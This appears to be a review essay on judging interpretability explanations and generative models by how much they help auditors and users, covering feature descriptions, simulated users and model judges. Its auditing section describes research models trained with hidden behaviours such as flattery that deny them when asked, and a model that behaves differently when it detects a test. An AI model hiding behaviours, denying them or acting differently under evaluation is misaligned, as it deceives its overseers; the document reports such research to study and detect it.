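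In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons in two ways. They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the text that its description covered, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

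A feature can also have a clear function but a low detection score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but they could find no simple pattern in the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, so anyone who relied on that score would probably have discarded it. They propose a separate score for such cases. They give a language model text written with the feature turned up and text written normally, and measure how much more likely the model rates the description given the first text than given the second. Any feature becomes easy to describe if turning it up makes the model repeat the same few words, so they compare features only at equal strength. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) likewise argues that a description should cover both what activates a feature and how the feature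 affects the output.

The scoring process is another source of error. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to how researchers set up the process, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of shortcuts in the test data. If a scorer can do well without using the description, a high score doesn't show that the description is good. A simple check is to score each feature with another feature's description as a placebo. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that if one model writes all the descriptions, it can repeat the same error across every feature. They suggest that experts review a random sample of the descriptions, such as 5%.

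### Auditing a model from its features

Even an accurate description is useful to an auditor only if it helps them reach the right conclusion about the model. Guo and colleagues tested whether descriptions do this in the third application of their decision framework. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. In each case, the decision-maker saw a comment, the text that one of the two models had generated from it, and descriptions of up to five of the most important internal features. It then judged whether the model that generated the text had been trained on toxic comments.

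Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and then made the decisions. The table shows how its accuracy changed compared with judging from the text alone.

| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

An ideal agent gained little from more than three features, because three already held almost all the useful information. Qwen's accuracy kept rising up to five features but remained far below what the ideal agent could reach. Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen was not extracting all the available information, and suggest that training might help.

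Another cause, at least as likely, is that Qwen lacked background knowledge. The ideal agent learns from labelled cases how often each feature goes with each model, but Qwen had no such cases and had to guess from the descriptions what a toxic model's features would look like. Qwen was also instructed to judge whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as whether that model's training data was toxic. Showing the decision-maker some labelled cases first would distinguish a failure to use the descriptions from a lack of background knowledge.

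No person made any of the decisions in the experiment, so it is not evidence about people. Every case also came from one of the same two models, and features that distinguish these two might not reveal toxic training in a third.

### Three tasks for people

Barez and colleagues propose tasks that would provide the missing evidence. Suppose a lender's language model gives lower scores to older applicants, and researchers find an internal feature that they describe as "signs of retirement".

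- **Prediction:** people say what the model will do with new inputs, for example whether mentioning a pension will turn an approval into a refusal.
- **Identification:** people see wrong decisions and try to find the cause. Researchers record how often they are right and how long they take.
- **Intervention:** people propose a repair, such as suppressing the feature, and researchers test whether it works.

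The measure for prediction is

explanation utility = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

and the measure for repairs has the same form. A fourth task checks whether different people describe the same feature in the same way.

A feature that succeeds at one task may fail at another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature may predict a property, help steer the model towards it, or be part of how the model decides, and that each claim needs its own test. In the lending example, the retirement feature could predict refusals perfectly while the model responded to dates of birth, in which case suppressing the feature would not change the model's decisions.

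The proposal should add a third group that sees descriptions of irrelevant features, because the placebo experiments on chess and hotel reviews showed that people who get no explanation are too weak a comparison. Barez and colleagues also warn that an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to an expert in lending, and vice versa.

Some studies with people have measured other things. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) collected subjective ratings after short sessions. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) states that explanations of neurons are meant for researchers and developers, but its 100 participants were online workers with experience of AI tasks. They rated how well the explanations fitted images. *Beyond Top Activations* cites a large experiment closer to the prediction task, where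 people used examples, not written descriptions, to predict whether an input would strongly activate a neuron.

Lincroft and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 61 people who had no background in AI. One group used PatchLens, a website for viewing and patching a model's internal activity. The other used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how such models are built. On 13 questions about how language models produce text, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The true difference could plausibly be from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Even so, the two groups rated their own understanding similarly (3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer). The experiment tested general knowledge of language models, so it does not show whether developers or auditors could use patching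 to predict or repair a particular model.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers have run two of the three tasks with AI systems as the participants. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about its hidden behaviour was right.

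The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface, and features from a sparse autoencoder helped little. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% and did not use the model's internals. With this tool, another language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text.

A tool could produce good evidence when tested on its own and still not help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes underused a tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Qwen's results in the toxic-comments audit fit this pattern.

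One objection is that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by prompting. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying behaviours that arose in models without being planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B was given code that generates random numbers from 2 to 11, but it gave the range as 2 to 9. The input names "max" and "min" caused this error, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

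In another test of counterfactual simulation, again with a model in the person's place, an AI predictor read conversations like this one and judged whether a specific change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Neither feature descriptions nor two other tools that put internal activity into words made the predictor more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. This held for two models under study and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as the cause of the other. For one tool, the output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where changing the prompt changed the behaviour.

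The predictor could read the models' internal activity but not alter it, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The finding is therefore not evidence against patching, which alters that activity. It also does not show what a human specialist could do with the same descriptions. But an auditor choosing between tools now has better evidence for varied prompting than for lists of described features.

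### Practical use and scientific understanding

How much these results matter depends on what the research is for. Barez and colleagues describe a pragmatic school, which judges the work by whether it helps with concrete problems. In one of its successes, researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. They found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without this awareness. They did not need a full account of how the model recognised tests. Guo and colleagues' framework fits this school, since it measures an explanation's value only by the decisions it improves.

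Researchers in the ambitious school want a complete account of how a model works. They argue that a model can pass every available test and still contain a mechanism that would cause harm in an untested situation, and that partial understanding cannot rule this out. AuditBench cannot refute this argument, because all of its hidden behaviours show up in the models' text if the auditor finds the right prompt. But the argument supports complete understanding, which current methods are far from providing. A partial list of features cannot rule out a harmful mechanism, so researchers still have to show in some other way that such a list is useful.

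Kowalska and Kwaśnicka defend the research differently, arguing that models are worth studying as systems in their own right. That is reason enough to do it. A biologist who works out how a cell divides has learned something even if no patient benefits. The explanations still need to be tested, because a false account of a mechanism is of no use to scientists or auditors.

Researchers also cannot check their features against the true ones. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrow ones, depending on the researchers' choices, and Williams and colleagues argue that there need not be a single correct way to divide up a network. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, a researcher who claims only to have found a mechanism should show experimentally that changing it has the predicted result.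 One who claims that the finding helps auditors should also compare auditors who have it with auditors who have only a good set of prompts.

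## Applying these findings to the evaluation of generative models

Researchers can judge generative models as they judge auditing tools, by how much they help the people who use them. Liao and Xiao (2023) argue for this approach in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*. They use explainable AI as a guide because explanations, like summaries, emails and advice, have no single correct version to be compared with.

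### The argument from use

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies build many different applications on the same few general models.
2. People need different things from different applications.
3. A benchmark score is only a proxy for those needs, so a model can score well and still fail to meet them.
4. Someone choosing a model for an application has to know whether it will meet its users' needs.
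5. Evaluation should therefore measure the distance between what a model does and what people need from it in particular uses, and help developers to reduce that distance.

Liao and Xiao call this distance the socio-technical gap, a term from Mark Ackerman, who studied how people work together through computers. Ackerman thought the gap would never close completely, because human activity is flexible and depends on its setting while software is rigid.

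The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the survey of criteria by usage context found the same variety of needs for explanations. The conclusion depends mostly on how poorly a benchmark predicts how well a model will serve people in a particular application. If one general score predicted this for every application, separate tests would be unnecessary.

### Ecological validity

Ecological validity is how well the conclusions of a laboratory study apply to the real situation researchers care about. Liao and Xiao turn it into two scales for rating any test of a model. Context realism is how closely the test resembles the way people will use the model. Human requirement realism is how well its measure captures what those people need.

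A test can rate well on one scale and badly on the other. For example, real office emails are a realistic context for testing summaries, but counting matching words is a poor measure of what the reader needs. Changing the context alone can also change a result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style prompts with messages like those a patient might send, and found that the format affected how well models judged the urgency of a case.

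### Six ways to test a summary

Liao and Xiao use the example of a model that summarises earlier messages to help someone write the next one. They assume that user research has found that a summary should cover the important points, be easy to understand and help the reader decide what to write.

Suppose Priya returns from leave to sixty unread messages. Her team has moved a client presentation to Thursday, and Sam has asked whether she can give it. Two models summarise the thread:

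- **Model A:** "The team has moved the client presentation to Thursday."
- **Model B:** "Can you present on Thursday? Sam needs an answer by five."

Both summaries are accurate, but only Model B's tells Priya that she has to reply.

A **standard benchmark** compares each summary with an annotator's reference, often written under a general instruction to be short and keep the important information. Suppose the reference is "The team moved the client presentation to Thursday." One common score is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. Model A gets 8/8 and Model B gets 1/8, so the benchmark scores Model A's summary far higher even though it is less useful.

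A **benchmark tied to a scenario** specifies what kind of text it covers. HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, labels each test by task, subject area and language, and adds measures such as bias and factual consistency. Priya's employer could use the labels to find results for workplace chats instead of news articles, and the factual consistency scores to avoid a model that invents facts. But both of these summaries are factually consistent, so that measure would not distinguish them. Liao and Xiao welcome HELM but want its scenarios to come from the ways people use models, not from the tasks that language researchers already study.

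For **general ratings**, people would judge qualities such as fluency and coherence, and both summaries would do well. For **ratings in context**, the raters would first read about Priya's situation and then say whether each summary would help her reply. They would probably prefer Model B, but they would be guessing what Priya needs, and nobody would find out whether she sent a suitable answer.

A **simulated user** is another language model that plays Priya and writes a reply from the summary. A program then checks whether the reply answers Sam. This test could expose Model A's omission cheaply across thousands of threads, but it would miss anything Priya does that the simulator doesn't, such as skimming the summary on her phone or distrusting it and opening the whole thread.

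In a **field study**, employees would use the tool at work for several weeks while researchers counted unanswered questions. The researchers might discover needs that nobody had listed, such as the need to acknowledge what colleagues wrote so that they don't feel slighted. But the study would be expensive, its results might not apply to other companies, and researchers could mistake the effects of a change in workload for effects of the tool. A controlled experiment would identify causes better, but in a less natural setting.

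### Deriving cheap tests from realistic ones

Liao and Xiao say researchers should derive cheaper tests from realistic ones and check the cheaper tests against them, so that not every new model needs a field study. They call this working "from the downstream up". In Priya's case, a field study might show that unanswered questions cause most of the trouble. Researchers could then have raters check whether a summary includes every question that awaits a reply, and later write a program that counts those questions automatically. Before relying on the program, they would check that summaries with better scores led to fewer unanswered questions at work.

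Language models are the most tempting cheap substitute because they can stand in for both a system's users and the people who rate it. Under this rule, each of these uses needs its own check.

### Language models as stand-in users

The most direct check comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of an illness and asked them to name conditions that might explain it and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

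| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. There are two possible reasons in the transcripts. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out information the model needed. And although the models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, people often left it out of their final answer.

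Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with the models. The models usually passed exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people. Across cases, their scores were unrelated to real people's scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing care. However, simulated patients tended to get a case right either every time or never, which would make any relationship look weaker.

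These comparisons are imprecise because they rest on only ten cases. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but an exam that supplies every detail cannot test that.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for customer service. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight, and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

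The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. About 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators tended to give all their details at the start and rarely complained when something went wrong. However, the agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following a complex role, so a simulator that is harder to deal with is not necessarily more realistic.

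The study also casts doubt on the benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the final database is correct. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The automatic score is therefore a poor substitute for asking customers. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, since a customer may not notice that the agent booked the wrong fare, and later audits found errors in the benchmark itself.

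How well a simulator works also depends on the model and the behaviour being simulated. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared users' next messages in real chatbot conversations with simulated ones. Real users objected more when the assistant challenged an opinion they had stated. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request, while another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users. This matters for tests of flattery, which often use a simulated user to challenge the model.

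Using several simulators may help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with one simulator showed the same weaknesses with unfamiliar simulators as with people. The rule worked here because a study with people came first and showed which simulator-based test to trust.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also replace the people who rate outputs. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) applied this to explainable AI by having GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability, from the viewpoint of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. To validate the ratings, they compared them with those of 48 people and found a correlation of .693.

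That figure is a correlation across only 32 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each combination of eight qualities and the four explanations without pictures. The 48 people rated explanations of a single case, about whether a telephone customer would leave.

Pooling the qualities can also produce a high correlation when the model and the people disagree about which explanation is better. Here is an invented example:

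| | People's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1, clarity | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Explanation 2, clarity | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Explanation 1, actionability | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Explanation 2, actionability | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The people prefer Explanation 1 on both qualities, and the model prefers Explanation 2. The rank correlation across the four rows is still 0.6, because both the people and the model give higher marks for clarity than for actionability. In the real data, people and GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations identically for simplicity and transparency, but in nearly opposite orders for actionability (correlation −0.894). With only four explanations, two random orders would match perfectly one time in 24, so none of these results is firm.

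Even if the judge agreed perfectly with people's ratings, this would not show that it can identify explanations that help them. The study did not measure understanding or decisions. The chess experiment and Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals showed that people's ratings can be a poor guide to both, and a judge that predicted such ratings exactly would be just as poor a guide.

The arithmetic of correlations leads to the same conclusion. If a judge's ratings correlate with people's ratings at r₁, and people's ratings correlate with their understanding at r₂, the correlation between the judge's ratings and understanding can be anywhere in the range

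r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ is .693 and r₂ is .39, the correlation between satisfaction and test results in the pension experiment, then the range is −.39 to .93. The judge's ratings could therefore be an excellent indicator of understanding or a misleading one, and researchers can find out which only by measuring understanding.

GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a deletion test (−.127). Deletion tests have their own flaws, but GPT-5.4 had little basis for judging faithfulness, because it was given the explanation and a description of the case, not the workings of the model being explained. Its prompt also named the explanation method and the type of model, so its ratings may partly reflect what people have written about them.

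Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using their judge to screen many explanations before a study with people, not to replace human evaluation. This is a reasonable way to find unclear explanations. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting model judges, argues that a judge's scores are valid only for particular uses. A judge validated for clarity therefore still needs a separate check for actionability.

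### Simulations built for one use

Programs can simulate people's use of explanations as well as their opinions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate program for each task and each kind of explanation. Each program gets the same information as a user-study participant would, learns from examples with the right answers, and then answers new questions. Its accuracy indicates whether the explanation contains the information the task requires.

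They compared these programs with people on three tasks. They took the human results for forward simulation from Hase and Bansal's earlier experiment, and recruited 80 online workers for each of the other two tasks, 20 for each kind of information. In the counterfactual task, participants judged whether increasing one feature would raise a model's output. In the debugging task, they judged whether a model's training data contained a particular error.

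| Task | Information shown | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Counterfactual | Shapley values | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Counterfactual | GAM, a model that is readable by design | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Counterfactual | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Debugging | Shapley values | 100% | 67.4% |
| Debugging | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Debugging | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
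| Debugging | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Explanations that gave the programs a large advantage also helped people. LIME was best for the counterfactual task but of little use for debugging, and a single quality score would have hidden that difference. Small differences in the programs' results did not carry over to people. The program did slightly better with Shapley values than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The program's accuracy also did not predict human accuracy, which was about 30 percentage points lower even with the best explanations.

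These simulations resemble the ideal agent in Hullman and colleagues' framework. If a well-trained program cannot do the task with an explanation, people probably can't either, unless they have relevant information that the program lacks. Researchers can then drop that explanation before paying participants. If the program succeeds, researchers still have to test whether people can use the information. Chen and colleagues say that their simulations should inform user studies, not replace them.

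### Cost and comparability

Liao and Xiao accept the expense of studies with people as a reason to use cheaper tests in early research, but not when an organisation is about to release a model widely, because a mistake would then affect far more people.

Researchers can also combine human and model ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a model rate every output and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the model predicts them poorly. In the simplest version, people rate a random sample. Suppose a judge model gives 1,000 summaries an average of 4.2 out of 5. People rate 100 of them and give an average of 3.6, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 4.3. The judge's ratings are 0.7 too high on this sample, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.5. For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents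 on many simulated tasks, repeating a smaller set with people, and reporting whether the ranking changes.

A second complaint, familiar from the healthcare studies of explanations, is that studies with people are hard to compare, and even their terms vary in meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks. The paper offers 33 guidelines, such as fixing the model's version during a study and checking whether the control group secretly used AI. Common standards will not produce a single ranking of models for all purposes, but people don't need one to choose a model for a particular task, such as summarising messages.

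### Models that change faster than studies

Developers may have replaced a model by the time a careful study of it appears. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured this delay in 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026. The average time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication grew from about four months to eighteen. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

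Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model, not the length of the research. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other research.

This does not settle the question. A trial might have started with a current model but taken two years, during which the developer abandoned that model family. It would then count as a trial of a discontinued model, although the delay came from the research. Only 22 trials named a family still in development, so that comparison is also imprecise.

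Their practical advice is sound either way. Researchers can design a trial that lets them swap in a newer model, and they should record the exact version they use, which only half of the trials did. Some findings also remain useful after a model is replaced. For example, patients will probably keep leaving symptoms out of their first message, so developers can use a study that finds this to decide what to test next.

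### The case for measuring general ability

Other researchers prefer to measure general abilities, such as reasoning, and leave the applications to the people who build them. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) helps explain this view by distinguishing evaluations that judge a learning method from those that predict what will happen when people use the model in an application. A researcher who wants to know which of two training methods works better has good reason to use a broad test with no particular user in mind. Developers also cannot foresee every use of a general model, and every use requires some ability. For example, conversational skill is not enough to help a patient if the model lacks medical knowledge.

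Liao and Xiao reply that tests of human ability became accepted by predicting how people later do in education and work, and that critics still doubt how well they predict this. Benchmarks for models would have to be checked in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who uses a general score to argue that a model will serve its users well, but it is not a reason to stop measuring ability for research. Bean and colleagues' results show that a model's ability does not always make it useful. Because they come from three models and ten medical cases, they do not rule out that more capable models are generally more useful.

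### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks have become more interactive. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) found that between matching periods of 2025 and 2026, the share of benchmark papers with interactive tests rose from 15.4% to 28.2%, and the share using models as judges rose from 35.5% to 40.3%. Interaction can mean working with software or a simulated user, so these figures do not show that more people took part. Developers have also built benchmarks, such as GDPval, from professional work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a meaningful step towards ecological validity but asks how to account for the way workers interact with the systems.

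Human evaluation has not grown at the same rate. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that the share of language processing papers that included it remained at about 20%, while the share of papers about generating long texts rose from around 30% to 50%. Half of the papers that the researchers examined by hand used model judges. Some had people and a model judge rate the same qualities, which makes it possible to check the judge. Their share was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In medicine, only 2.5% of the publications that Bin Tareaf and colleagues studied were randomised, controlled or prospective studies, and that share had stopped rising by 2026.

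There are nevertheless more studies of what people achieve with generative models. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on both tests, but their advantage was smaller after a week. The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. If the students chose how to use it, those who wanted a tutor may also have been keener to learn. Rating the finished essays could not have revealed these effects, because it would not measure what the students remembered.

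CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computations in scientific papers. Because agents had largely solved it, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead compared people doing this work with and without an agent in a small randomised study. People with an agent finished faster and recovered better from obstacles. With five participants and 20 papers, the study is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it tests whether agents help people do this work, which the benchmark does not measure.

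*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish three results in their reports on new models: how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. The paper is about harmful uses, but the medical study shows why all three are needed for ordinary uses too. Judged on their own results, the models would have looked ready for patients. The results of people using the models, taken alone, might have suggested only that the cases were hard, but the control group did better at naming the condition with a search engine.
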